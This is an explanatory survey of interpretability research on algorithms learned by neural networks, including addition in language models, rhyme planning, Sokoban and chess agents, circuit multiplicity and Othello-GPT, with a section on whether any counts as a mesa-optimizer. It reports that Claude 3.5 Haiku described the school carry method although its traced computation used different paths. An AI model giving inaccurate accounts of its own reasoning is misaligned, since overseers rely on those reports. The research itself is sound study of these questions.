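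A Fourier transform of GPT-J's activations after the first layer showed strong waves with periods of 2, 5 and 10. The numbers up to 99 also lay roughly on a straight line along one direction. Kantamneni and Tegmark therefore modelled each number a as a combination of nine quantities: a itself, and the cosine and sine of 2πa/T for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100. They included the period of 100 partly because people count in tens. A circle combined with a straight line makes a helix, the shape of a spiral staircase, and this model combines four circles with the same line.

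On this account the model adds by rotating, as in the Clock algorithm. For 36 + 59, the positions are these fractions of a full turn:

| Period | 36 | 59 | Sum | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | Odd |
| 5 | 1/5 | 4/5 | 0 | Multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 6/10 | 9/10 | 5/10 | Ends in 5 |
| 100 | 36/100 | 59/100 | 95/100 | 95, or close to it |

The three small circles determine a number's last digit, and the large one gives its approximate size. On the large circle, 94 and 95 are only 3.6 degrees apart, but they are on opposite sides of the smallest circle. The numbers 85 and 95 share the same position on every small circle, so the large circle is needed to separate them. Only the straight line separates 95 from 195.

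Kantamneni and Tegmark tested the helix by running GPT-J on a sum with the wrong first number and replacing that number's activations with the values the helix predicts for the right one. At the best layer, this raised the logit of the right answer by 7.21, compared with 8.34 when they copied in the real activations. Using the helix's circles without its line raised the logit by 6.83, and using a polynomial with nine terms raised it by 3.09. A helix fitted to the numbers in scrambled order had no causal effect. Removing the helix from the activations did about as much damage as removing the activations altogether.

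For some other tasks (multiplying by 1.5, dividing by 5 and solving x − a = 0), the helix restored less than the nine directions in which the real activations vary most, so the models may also store numbers in some other form.

In GPT-J, attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices for a and b to the last position. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 produce a helix for a + b, and those in layers 19 to 27 turn it into logits. Patching 20 of the 448 heads had 83.9% of the effect of patching all the heads, and patching 11 of the 28 MLPs was enough for 95% of the effect of patching all the MLPs.

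Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the multiplication step, in which the MLPs turn two helices into the helix for the sum. Yip and colleagues explained this step in much smaller networks. Until it is explained in GPT-J, the evidence can't show whether the model uses the Clock algorithm, the Pizza algorithm or some other way of rotating. The helix for the sum also mattered less in Llama3.1-8B than in the other two models, and the Clock algorithm may be only one of several methods that work together.

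### A bag of heuristics

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) had already studied GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, along with two Llama models, and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They argue that the models combine many narrow rules rather than following an algorithm or memorising answers.

"Arithmetic Without Algorithms: Language Models Solve Math With a Bag of Heuristics" covers all four basic operations and gives the most detail for Llama3-8B. The circuit it describes consists of most of the MLPs and a few attention heads, which copy the numbers and the operator to the last position. This circuit alone achieves 96% of the full model's performance, on a measure based on the correct answer's logit. It needs only about 200 neurons, roughly 1.5%, in each of the later MLP layers.

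Plotting each neuron's output against the two numbers revealed simple patterns. One neuron is active for subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the logits of the numbers in that range. Other neurons respond, for example, when a number is even or falls in a certain range. For 226 − 68, many such neurons each add a little to the logit of 158, and together they raise it above the logit of every other number.

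An automated procedure matched 91% of the top 3,200 neurons for each operation to at least one rule. It accepted a match when the problems that activate a neuron overlapped by more than 60% with the problems the rule covers, so a matched neuron may fit its rule only loosely.

Nikankin and colleagues then switched off all the neurons for one rule at a time. Accuracy fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points on problems to which the rule applies, and by less on other problems. Several rules support each answer, so the model usually still answers correctly without one of them. When they switched off neurons for many of the rules that apply to a particular problem, accuracy fell much further. In Pythia-6.9B, switching off 25 such neurons per layer was enough to bring it close to zero.

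These rules also develop differently from an algorithm learned through grokking. In Pythia, neurons took on their final rules gradually between step 23,000, the first checkpoint with good arithmetic, and step 143,000, the last checkpoint. Nikankin and colleagues found no sign that the rules replaced an earlier mechanism.

### Tracing 36 + 59

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model released in October 2024, computed a single sum. They used a transcoder, a second model trained to reproduce the MLPs' outputs through features that are mostly inactive at any one time. They graphed how these features influence one another on one prompt, then tested the important links by changing features in Haiku itself.

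For 36 + 59, the graph has two main paths:

- Rough size: features for numbers near 36 and near 60 activate a feature for a sum near 92.
- Last digit: features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activate a feature for a sum ending in 5.

The number nearest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95. The rough path's estimate can be off by up to four in either direction without changing the answer.

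When the researchers asked Haiku how it had found 95, it described the school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. Nothing in the graph corresponds to this method. Haiku learned to explain addition from explanations in its training text, and it learned separately how to add.

The feature for adding numbers ending in 6 and 9 also works outside explicit sums. It was active in a list of citations where the model had to predict the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The volume number ends in 6, and the year before the journal's first volume ends in 9, so the correct year, 1995, ends in 5. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for adding two numbers ending in 9, the prediction changed to 1998. Haiku therefore has a reusable rule for adding last digits, not just a memory of particular sums.

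Lindsey and colleagues get satisfying explanations for only about a quarter of the prompts they try, and the cases they publish are the successes. Their transcoder only approximates the model and does not explain its attention patterns.

### How far the accounts conflict

Much of the conflict is about the level of description. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted waves to the neurons' inputs, while Nikankin and colleagues classified the neurons' outputs, after everything below a threshold had been cut off. With this cut-off, a neuron whose input is a wave with a period of 10 can respond only to sums ending in 5, for example. A slow wave combined with the straight line can likewise produce a neuron that responds to a range such as 150 to 180. Haiku's two paths are consistent with this account, since the last-digit path supplies what the small circles would and the rough path supplies what the large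 circle and the line would.

Each method also tends to find the structure it looks for, whether that is waves or categories of neurons that people find natural. Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge the bias towards natural categories in their own work. Both descriptions are incomplete. The fitted waves gave about 75% of the performance of the real neuron inputs, and the neurons were matched to rules loosely enough that other structure could be present.

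There is still disagreement about whether the neurons form a single procedure. Rotation applies the same rule to every pair of digits, whereas a lookup table needs an entry for each pair, and Haiku's feature for 6 and 9 looks like one such entry. But a layer of neurons could also use many such entries to carry out a rotation, much as the small networks use many neurons to approximate an integral. Settling the question would require reading the weights, which nobody has done for these models.

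Neither account includes much about which sums a model gets wrong, although GPT-J misses about a fifth of them. Nikankin and colleagues expected fewer rules to apply to the problems that Llama3-8B fails, but found slightly more. However, the rules gave the right answer a little less support on those problems. Both studies also excluded numbers longer than one token, for which a general method for addition would matter most.

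### A rhyme chosen in advance

Planning helps a language model write rhyming poetry, because a line has to end in a rhyme and the words before it have to lead there. Lindsey and colleagues gave the language model Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for two candidate rhymes, "rabbit" and "habit", were active at the line break, before Haiku wrote the second line.

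When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the line tended to end in "habit" instead, and the words before it changed to fit. In the graph for the word "like", the "rabbit" features also influenced the wording by activating features for comparisons. Injecting "rabbit" or "green" into 25 other poems made the line end in the injected word 70% of the time. Changing the features had this effect only when done at the line break.

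This is good evidence that Haiku sometimes chooses a word early and writes towards it. The researchers found features for planned words in about half of the poems they examined. In the rest, Haiku may not have planned, or the transcoder may have missed the plan, and the researchers can't tell which. The plan is also a single target word, which is much simpler than the Sokoban agent's route. Features for two candidate words were active together, but the experiments don't show that Haiku compared the lines they would lead to.

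### Rhymes in open models

Outside researchers can't repeat the experiment on Haiku because its weights are not public. They have tried similar tests on open models, with mixed results.

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, count a model as planning only if an internal representation causes it to produce a certain later word and shapes the words in between so that the later word fits. They found both effects in Qwen-3 models on short phrases. To complete "Someone who handles financial records is", the model has to choose "an" because "accountant" comes next. The 14-billion-parameter model got "an" right more than 80% of the time, while the two smallest always chose "a". Switching off the features for the planned word made "an" less likely.

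Rhyming couplets met only the first condition. Steering the rhyme features at the end of the first line changed the rhyme about 40% of the time in the larger models, but the new second line led up to the new rhyme no better than the original second line did. Near the end of the second line, the model mostly takes the rhyme from the first line.

In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic. They tested 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters and found that steering changed both the rhyme and the words before it. In another test, they gave the models only the second line of a couplet, without its last word. The models still completed it with a word from the original rhyme family more often than chance. This standard is less strict than Hanna and Ameisen's, since even a slight tendency of the line to suggest the rhyme would meet it.

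Maar and colleagues also chose the steering position that worked best, which could be the last word of the first line. That word determines the rhyme, so a model could use it later to produce a rhyme without having planned one. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, therefore tested the last word and the line break separately.

Probes could detect the coming rhyme at the line break in the largest Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models. In Gemma-3-27B, patching in line-break activations from a couplet with a different rhyme at layer 33 produced that rhyme 63% of the time. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, patching the line break had almost no effect at any layer, whereas patching the last word worked throughout. Of the three models, only Gemma relies on the rhyme information at the line break.

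Ma and Rui found that five attention heads in layers 28 and 30 of Gemma carry the rhyme from the last word to the line break. Changing only what these heads carry made the model produce the other rhyme 57% of the time, about 90% of the effect of replacing all the activations at the line break. None of the heads had a measurable effect alone, so testing them one at a time would have missed the mechanism.

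### Search written out in text

Reasoning models write long deliberations before they answer, and in a board game these can look like search. In *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) had 27 models play four-in-a-row on a 4 × 9 board where players may place a piece on any empty square. They used GPT-5 to turn the written reasoning into trees of the moves each model had considered. Commercial models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 return only summaries of their reasoning, so the analysis covers the 14 models whose full reasoning text was available.

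Models that considered more first moves won more often. How many moves ahead they looked made no significant difference once the researchers controlled for the number of first moves considered. However, models that searched more widely also searched more deeply, and the sample is too small to rule out a modest benefit from depth. The average maximum depth was 1.78 moves, counting each side's turn separately, compared with an estimated 4 to 6 for human players.

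Chen and colleagues also asked whether the deeper lines affect the choice of move. If move A looks better than move B at first but the opponent's best reply makes it worse, a player who uses the deeper line picks B, while a short-sighted player picks A. For every model, a short-sighted rule predicted the moves better than a rule that used the whole tree. When the two rules disagreed and one predicted the move correctly, it was the short-sighted rule 1,236 times and the whole-tree rule 512 times.

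They then deleted parts of the text from three models' reasoning and let each model choose again:

| Text deleted | Moves changed |
|---|---|
| Final decision | 0.0% to 2.1% |
| Final decision and everything about the chosen move | 32.0% to 60.2% |
| The same, but keeping paragraphs on its immediate consequences | 2.5% to 4.5% |
| Final decision and everything about the main alternative | 0.0% to 1.2% |

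Restoring the deeper paragraphs as well lowered the middle figures by at most 2.1 points. The written reasoning therefore influences the move, but the deeper paragraphs add little. This argument has a gap, because a paragraph about a move's immediate consequences may state a verdict that the model reached by looking further ahead. Keeping that verdict could make the deeper paragraphs unnecessary even if they helped the model reach it.

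In 40% to 68% of cases, the model chose the same move even after everything it had written about that move was removed. It may have reached the choice again within its layers or from the remaining text, but we can't tell which from this experiment.

### Inside a model that learns tic-tac-toe

Nagar and Tan (2026), in *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*, studied the internals of small language models during reinforcement learning on tic-tac-toe. The models had 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters and wrote out reasoning before each move. Before this training, they chose the best move at most 8% of the time, even when forced to use the required answer format. After it, they chose the best move 27% to 76% of the time.

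To find out what had changed, Nagar and Tan mapped the activations for all 5,478 positions and measured how clearly the main axis of the map separated different kinds of position. They used the F-statistic, which is higher when groups lie further apart relative to the spread within them. In the middle of the best model, training changed it as follows:

| Property of the position | F before | F after |
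|---|---|---|
| Whose turn it is | 5,285 | 316 |
| Stage of the game | 274 | 2,330 |
| Strategic situation, such as having to block | 82 | 194 |
| Symmetry class | 26 | 12 |

By contrast, even before training, probes on the full activations could decode the turn and the stage perfectly, and the strategic situation and the symmetry class partly. These results barely changed during training, so training had rearranged information that was already there. The models chose matching moves on mirrored or rotated boards only about 57% of the time, whether or not they had trained on those boards, so they had hardly learned that such boards are equivalent.

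Nagar and Tan conclude that the models improved by using what is explicit in the prompt rather than by learning strategy. This conclusion is too strong, because they took their readings at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning. Those readings would not detect a fork or a block that the model works out in its written text, a limitation they acknowledge.

They also patched activations between pairs of boards with different best moves. With patching at layer 25 of 28, the model answered with the other board's best move in 66 of 100 pairs, compared with 10 without patching and 12 when the activations came from an unrelated board. Patching at layers 13, 17 and 21 had no effect. This shows that the choice is present near the output, but not how the model arrived at it.

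### Values that the agent does not act on

In *Represented but Not Used*, Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026) asked why language-model agents repeat useless actions. In one task, an agent crosses a 5 × 5 grid and can see only the four neighbouring squares, but its prompt records what it has seen. The best of the three models, Qwen2.5-32B, reached the goal 58% of the time, and its path contained a back-and-forth loop in 42% of attempts.

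The researchers trained a probe to read how good each of the four possible moves was, based on the shortest route through the squares seen so far. In 34% to 58% of situations, depending on the model, the probe identified the best move while the agent chose a worse one. In less than 2%, the agent chose the best move and the probe did not identify it. In a simulated web shop, where the probe compared pairs of products to click on, only the probe was right in 40% to 44% of cases, and only the agent was right in 8% to 13%.

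This resembles the chess puzzles where Leela finds the right move but plays another, though the evidence that the agent itself represents the answer is weaker. The researchers trained the probe on correct values, and the activations also contain an accurate map of the squares seen so far, so the probe may do part of the evaluation itself. But the probe outperformed a simple rule based on straight-line grid distance, including where the agent had to go around an obstacle, so it uses more information than the direction of the goal.

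Editing the activations along the probe's direction had little consistent effect on the agent's choice. Luo and colleagues got better results with a different direction, learned from how activations change when the values of the actions change. Steering towards the move the probe ranked highest raised the success rate on the grid from 14% to 30% for the weakest model and from 59% to 68% for the strongest. On the grid, they also replaced moves into known obstacles or off the board with the highest-scoring valid move, which may account for some of the gain. In the web shop, average reward rose for all three models, by 0.028 to 0.094 on a scale from 0 to 1.

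## What the cases share and where they differ

The evidence for these learned algorithms varies in strength and in how much of each network it covers. In the table, grade 1 means the information is present, grade 2 means the network uses it, grade 3 means researchers can explain the weights that compute it, and grade 4 means the explanation predicts behaviour on new inputs.

| Task | Procedure claimed | Grade reached | Share explained | Networks checked | Known failures |
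|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modular addition | Adding angles on circles (Clock or Pizza) | Much of 3; 4 for one network cut down to a single circle | 95% of the variance in the main network's logits | Hundreds, most of them only with automatic measures | Many embeddings are not circles and remain unexplained |
| Combining permutations | Matrices that permute a few vectors | 3 | Guarantees 50.4% accuracy on average | 100 | Does not fit 45 of the 100 |
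| Paths in trees | Climbing from the goal | 2; 3 for the first two layers | Nearly all performance on paths of up to five edges | 1 | Longer paths also need parallel chains and a heuristic |
| Paths in graphs | Path-merging | 2 | Almost all inputs | One per training set | Fails well beyond the training depths; hard to learn on larger graphs |
| Sokoban | Growing, pruning and comparing routes | Part of 3 | 75 of 96 channels labelled | 5 | Order of the boxes unexplained; long routes fade |
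| Chess (Leela) | Look-ahead to the third move | 2 | Not measured | 1 in depth, others in part | Weaker without sacrifices; late layers drop some right moves |
| Addition in language models | Rotation on a helix, or many narrow rules | 2 | About 75% of neuron-input performance (helix) | 3 for the helix, 4 for the rules | Says little about which sums go wrong |

The shares of behavior explained measure different things, so they can be compared only roughly, but the explanations clearly become less complete as the tasks grow. A formula with five fitted numbers reproduces most of the modular-addition network's output. Nobody has estimated how many of Leela's moves depend on look-ahead.

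How well researchers understand a network depends on more than the size of its task. The tree network and the Sokoban agent each have a little over a million weights, and Sokoban is by far the harder task, yet researchers understand more of the Sokoban agent's weights. Its design helps, because it applies the same small kernels to every square and many of its channels can be interpreted individually. Taufeeque and colleagues believe their description is the most detailed of any network this complex. They compare it with the work on Claude 3.5 Haiku, whose many small explanations would together form a larger graph than theirs. But each of those explanations rests on effects measured on one prompt, whereas an explanation of the weights applies to every input.

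Evidence of the fourth grade is rare. Networks that are almost always right make few mistakes for an explanation to predict. Leela and the language models make mistakes, but the explanations don't predict which positions or sums these networks will get wrong.

Most of these networks build their answers by repeating a similar step. The tree network climbs one edge per layer, path-merging can double the distance covered at each step, and the Sokoban agent lengthens its routes square by square. The Sokoban agent reuses its weights at every tick, but a transformer's layers share no weights, so each layer has to learn its own copy of the step. NicholasKees and janus (2022), in *Searching for Search*, gave this as a reason to doubt that transformers learn algorithms that call the same subroutine many times. Another forum post, *Clarifying mesa-optimization*, shared this doubt and predicted that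 networks that solve mazes or play chess would rely on heuristics that resemble parts of a search procedure, instead of applying one procedure repeatedly.

For path-finding, the prediction was mostly wrong. The tree network and the path-merging networks are transformers, and each learned the same step in several layers. The prediction did better where the problem was too large for the network. On paths too long to climb in the available layers, the tree network adds parallel chains and a rule of thumb about dead ends. In chess, a 15-layer network can work through only a tiny part of the possible continuations, and it probably relies mostly on heuristics. One commenter on the post had expected something similar for packing problems, where a network with enough layers might learn the exact procedure and a shallower one might learn an approximation.

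### What counts as search

Whether any of these networks searches depends on the definition of search. The most influential definition comes from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019), which introduced the term mesa-optimizer. The paper defines an optimizer as a system that looks through a space of options, such as outputs or plans, for those that score high on an objective "explicitly represented within the system". Because this definition concerns the internal computation, good results alone don't make a system an optimizer. A bottle cap reliably keeps water in a bottle but runs no search, although the person who designed it did.

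Hubinger said on the podcast AXRP (2021) that optimization is notoriously difficult to define, and that he and his colleagues deliberately chose a mechanistic definition for the paper. They chose it because they worry about systems that pursue a coherent but unsafe objective, and they assume that a system that searches will have a coherent one. In a footnote, they say it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for this.

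The slides by Taufeeque and colleagues define search more narrowly, as considering many plans and picking the best by some criterion. Hubinger and colleagues' wording would also cover a system that narrows down its options without ever forming a complete plan.

NicholasKees and janus doubt that anyone has a clear enough idea of search to look for it. People rarely list whole solutions and score them. Someone planning a long trip starts by knowing it will require a flight, whatever the exact destination, and a strong chess player thinks about threats and familiar groups of pieces. A network might likewise search over constraints or subgoals. Looking for complete candidate moves would then turn up nothing, which would be only weak evidence that the network doesn't search.

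A looser definition of search doesn't help much, because it also covers systems that don't do what worries people about search, such as an image classifier that narrows an enormous range of possible pictures down to one label, or a thermostat that selects between "up" and "down". Confusion over the definition affects what gets called search more than it affects the research. Researchers can still find out which options a network represents, what it compares, and whether the comparison depends on predicted outcomes.

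Path-merging explores a graph thoroughly, and most computer scientists would call that search. It is a borderline case under Hubinger and colleagues' definition, because the options are vertices and the only score is whether a set of reachable vertices includes the goal. It doesn't meet the narrower definition, because the network never forms two paths and compares them.

An even simpler network finds routes by elimination, without proposing candidates. *a recurrent cnn finds maze paths by filling dead ends*, a post about work at the research organisation FAR AI, describes a recurrent network trained on 9 × 9 mazes and run on a 33 × 33 one. Judging by its output after each of 40 iterations, the network marks squares with walls on three sides as dead ends and spreads the mark back to the nearest junction. It continues until only the route between start and goal is left. These mazes have no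 loops, so each has only one such route. A test that looks for candidate solutions would miss this kind of procedure.

The Sokoban agent comes closest to search in the narrower sense. It can hold two routes for the same box, and one suppresses the other, but it lacks a proper evaluation of where each route leads. The weights that settle the comparison also favor "down" slightly over "right", which can decide between two equally good routes.

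Jenner and colleagues claim only that Leela looks ahead in certain positions, and Cruz's results suggest that it sometimes follows two lines of play. Neither result shows that it builds a search tree. *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization*, part of the 2019 work, suggested that a plain network trained by reward to play chess well would plausibly have to learn something like an internal tree search. Leela's network does not quite fit that description, because it learned by imitating a tree search. Still, it plays far better than most amateurs in a single pass, and nobody has found a search tree inside it.

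Leela does have a value output that evaluates positions, but it probably does not apply this evaluation to imagined positions when it chooses a move. Sandmann and colleagues found puzzles where later layers dropped the right move. In nearly all of them, the value output rated the position after that move as better when the network received that position as input. If the network had run the same evaluation internally on the position after each candidate move, it would rarely have missed the right one.

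*Clarifying mesa-optimization* offers a better description of Leela. It compares a network to a grandmaster who has one second to move and so calculates very little, relying instead on heuristics that came from years of calculation. On this view, optimization comes in degrees, and it is not meaningful to ask whether a network "truly" does it. The comparison suits Leela unusually well because a tree search supplied its training targets.

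### Is the Sokoban agent a mesa-optimizer?

Taufeeque and colleagues write that their work answers "in the affirmative" the question of whether agentic mesa-optimizers exist. The word "agentic" distinguishes their agent from an earlier candidate, transformers that fit a linear regression to the examples in their prompt. These transformers may optimize something internally, but they don't act in an environment.

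There is a good case for the claim, because the network learned from reward alone to build routes, choose between them and follow the one it chooses. Its path channels also contain nothing like the training reward's penalty for each step. Taufeeque and colleagues treat this as a harmless example of a mismatch between the learned objective and the training objective, a danger described in the theory of mesa-optimizers.

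A sceptic can interpret the missing step cost differently. Hubinger and colleagues require an objective that the system represents and uses to score its options. The Sokoban agent usually takes short routes because they connect sooner, so this preference comes from how it builds routes, not from a score. The 2019 paper uses plants as its example of organisms that don't optimize, because they follow heuristics that evolution selected but don't represent what those heuristics are for. The agent's preference for short routes is similar. If activation strength also depends on whether a route is straight or which direction it starts in, it is hard to say what objective the activations measure.

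Getting boxes onto targets is a better candidate for an objective that the network represents. The network has channels that mark the targets, and routes extend backward from them. NicholasKees and janus expect a general-purpose search to take its target as an input, separate from the search machinery. The agent meets this condition to a limited extent, since the targets' positions vary between levels. A further test would be to move a target's mark inside the network without changing the board and see whether the routes re-form towards the new square.

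However, the agent can't take on a different kind of goal. Its kernels encode the movement of boxes towards targets, and nothing suggests that it could plan to keep boxes off them. The FAR AI post makes this objection to its own maze network, which is "technically a learned optimizer" because it can connect any two points, but has too limited a range of goals to be very useful for studying more capable optimizers. The objection still applies to the Sokoban agent, although Sokoban is a richer task and the agent handles more boxes than it trained on.

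The agent can meet Hubinger and colleagues' definition even though it is tied to one game, because the definition sets no minimum range of goals. But the restriction limits what researchers can learn from the agent about systems whose objectives and procedures would generalize to the real world, which worried Hubinger and colleagues most.

The agent is certainly a learned planner. Calling it a mesa-optimizer requires accepting activation strength as an objective, which is a stretch. The agent may be more useful as evidence on the question in the 2019 footnote, because it shows that a network can compare options without having a coherent score for them.

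### Can several explanations pass the same tests?

More than one explanation of a network may fit the evidence. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a minimal example. The input X is 0 or 1, two internal nodes, A and B, each copy it, and the output is 1 if either node is 1. A researcher who keeps A and sets B to zero still gets the right output every time, and so does one who keeps only B. Preferring the smallest circuit doesn't help to choose between them, since both have one node.

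Intervening on single nodes shows which explanation is correct. If X is 1 and a researcher sets A to zero in the full network, the output stays at 1 because B is still active, but the explanation that contains only A predicts 0. The explanation that contains only B fails in the same way when B is set to zero. Only the explanation with both nodes predicts the output correctly in both cases.

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for this problem in networks small enough for them to list every candidate explanation. In a network that computed exclusive or, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1, they found 85 circuits that gave perfect outputs. Each circuit had about 536 possible readings on average, for a total of more than 45,000. Two readings can use different logical steps and still always agree, as "a or b, but not both" and "a without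 b, or b without a" do.

Méloux and colleagues also started from an algorithm and looked for places in the network that could implement it. Fewer than 2% of the networks had only one such mapping. They caution that these are toy networks, so the numbers may not carry over to larger ones.

Later work found many circuits for one behaviour in pretrained language models too. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that several circuits with little overlap can be faithful to the same behaviour. The number of possible circuits grows so quickly with model size that some must produce nearly identical results, and small differences don't matter as long as the model scores its answer clearly above the alternatives.

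In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia language models for one copying task, in which a model that has seen A B C D and later sees A B C has to output D. They varied only how common the tokens were. The circuits had different connections and seemed to be specialised for rare or common tokens, but connections found with one kind of token also helped with the others. In all but the smallest model, the connections that appeared in the circuits for most token frequencies were enough for at least 99% of the performance.

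Makou and colleagues conclude that the extraction method picks one of many equivalent sets of connections, and that small differences in the input can change which set it picks. As a check, they trained small transformers to follow two different rules depending on a cue. In six of these, ablations had confirmed that the rules used different parts of the network, and the same tests detected the difference. The tests can therefore detect separate mechanisms, although they might miss a difference at the level of single features or token positions.

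Circuits are not always interchangeable in this way. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) states that explanations need not be unique, but reports that the circuits it studied differed in function. The equivalence found in the copying task may therefore not hold for other tasks or models.

Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, tested how much of a group of neurons is needed to produce an effect. The model answered two-step questions, such as one about *The Lion King* in which the first step gives Simba and the second gives the final answer, Scar. For each question, Yavuz set 12 selected neurons to the values they have when the model answers only the first step. This often made the model prefer the first step's answer, such as "Simba", while changing 12 random neurons never did. Because a group of 12 neurons has only 4,096 subsets, Yavuz could test them all.

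For the *Lion King* question, the smallest subset that changed the answer had four neurons in Qwen3-1.7B, seven in Gemma-3-1B and eight in Llama-3.2-1B. Where the full group worked, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change the answer on 3 of 10 questions for Qwen, 7 of 10 for Llama and 7 of 8 for Gemma. Such pairs were more common when the model had only a slight preference for its answer, but Yavuz chose the cut-off for "slight" after seeing some of the data.

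Another of Yavuz's experiments shows that a group of neurons can pass the usual tests without carrying the relevant information. Setting 12 neurons to zero in a smaller Qwen model reduced its preference for the right capital city by 27%, while setting random neurons to zero had almost no effect. But replacing the 12 neurons' values with those from other capital questions also changed almost nothing. The neurons supplied a nearly constant signal that the model needed, and apparently no information about the particular city.

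Some philosophers of science would not expect a unique explanation. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) rejects the idea that a network has one true decomposition and defends explanatory pluralism, the view that different descriptions serve different purposes. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, point out that the field has no precise notion of a valid interpretation. They propose asking instead whether two models share an interpretation, which may be easier than determining what that interpretation is.

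Accepting several explanations at once makes more sense in some disputes over learned algorithms than in others. A language model's neurons can each follow narrow rules and together rotate numbers on a helix. For permutations, the two original explanations made competing claims about how the same neurons compute the answer, and only proved bounds on accuracy showed how much the coset explanation left unspecified. Many explanations may pass a weak test without being equally good.

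### Othello-GPT: a map of the board without a plan

A network can represent its world accurately and use that representation without planning. The standard example is Othello-GPT, a transformer with 25 million parameters that Li and colleagues trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello. Players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board, and a move turns over any opposing discs it traps in a line. The network's input doesn't include the board. It predicts which moves are legal, and its training games consist of random legal moves, so looking ahead would not improve its predictions.

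Li and colleagues could read the board from the network with a nonlinear probe but not with a linear one. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that a linear probe was 99.6% accurate when squares were labelled "mine", "yours" and "empty", compared with at most 75% when they were labelled black, white and empty. Changing the labels revealed a regular pattern that had looked irregular, as taking logarithms did for modular multiplication.

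The network also uses this map. Nanda and colleagues added the probe's direction to the activations to change the owner of one disc on this map, then compared the network's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions averaged 0.10 errors per position, compared with 2.72 when they left the activations unchanged.

To predict a move, the network still has to apply the rules of the game to its map of the board. Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, tried to describe each neuron with a decision tree, a chain of at most four yes-or-no questions about the board and the last move. This worked well for 913 of the 2,048 neurons in layer 5. Many of these neurons detect a pattern that makes a move legal, such as an opposing disc trapped on a diagonal.

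Singh and colleagues then switched off the neurons for one pattern at a time. For the 48 squares outside the centre, the probability of the move fell below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of positions where that pattern made the move legal, and in 0.76% of positions where another pattern did. The effect was largely specific to the pattern, but in most positions the network still gave the move a substantial probability, so other mechanisms must contribute.

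The account in which the network first works out the board and then applies the rules is also incomplete. Nanda and colleagues found that from about the middle of the game, the network sometimes has the right legal moves at an earlier layer than the complete board, and this becomes more common towards the end. By then there are few empty squares and most are legal moves, so a simpler rule may be enough. Editing the network's internal board still changes the predicted moves at this stage, with only 0.112 errors per position, so the network continues to use that board alongside whatever shortcut it has learned.

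Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello and concluded that all of them learn the layout of the board. They also had the models produce two moves in a row to test longer-term planning. With the full set of artificial games, the error rate rose from under 0.1% for one move to 2.8–6.2% for two. With real championship games, it rose from 3.3–13.7% to 21.9–37.2%. However, they counted any legal move as correct. Producing a legal second move requires updating the board once more, but not choosing the first move with the second in mind, so even a perfect score would not have been evidence of planning.
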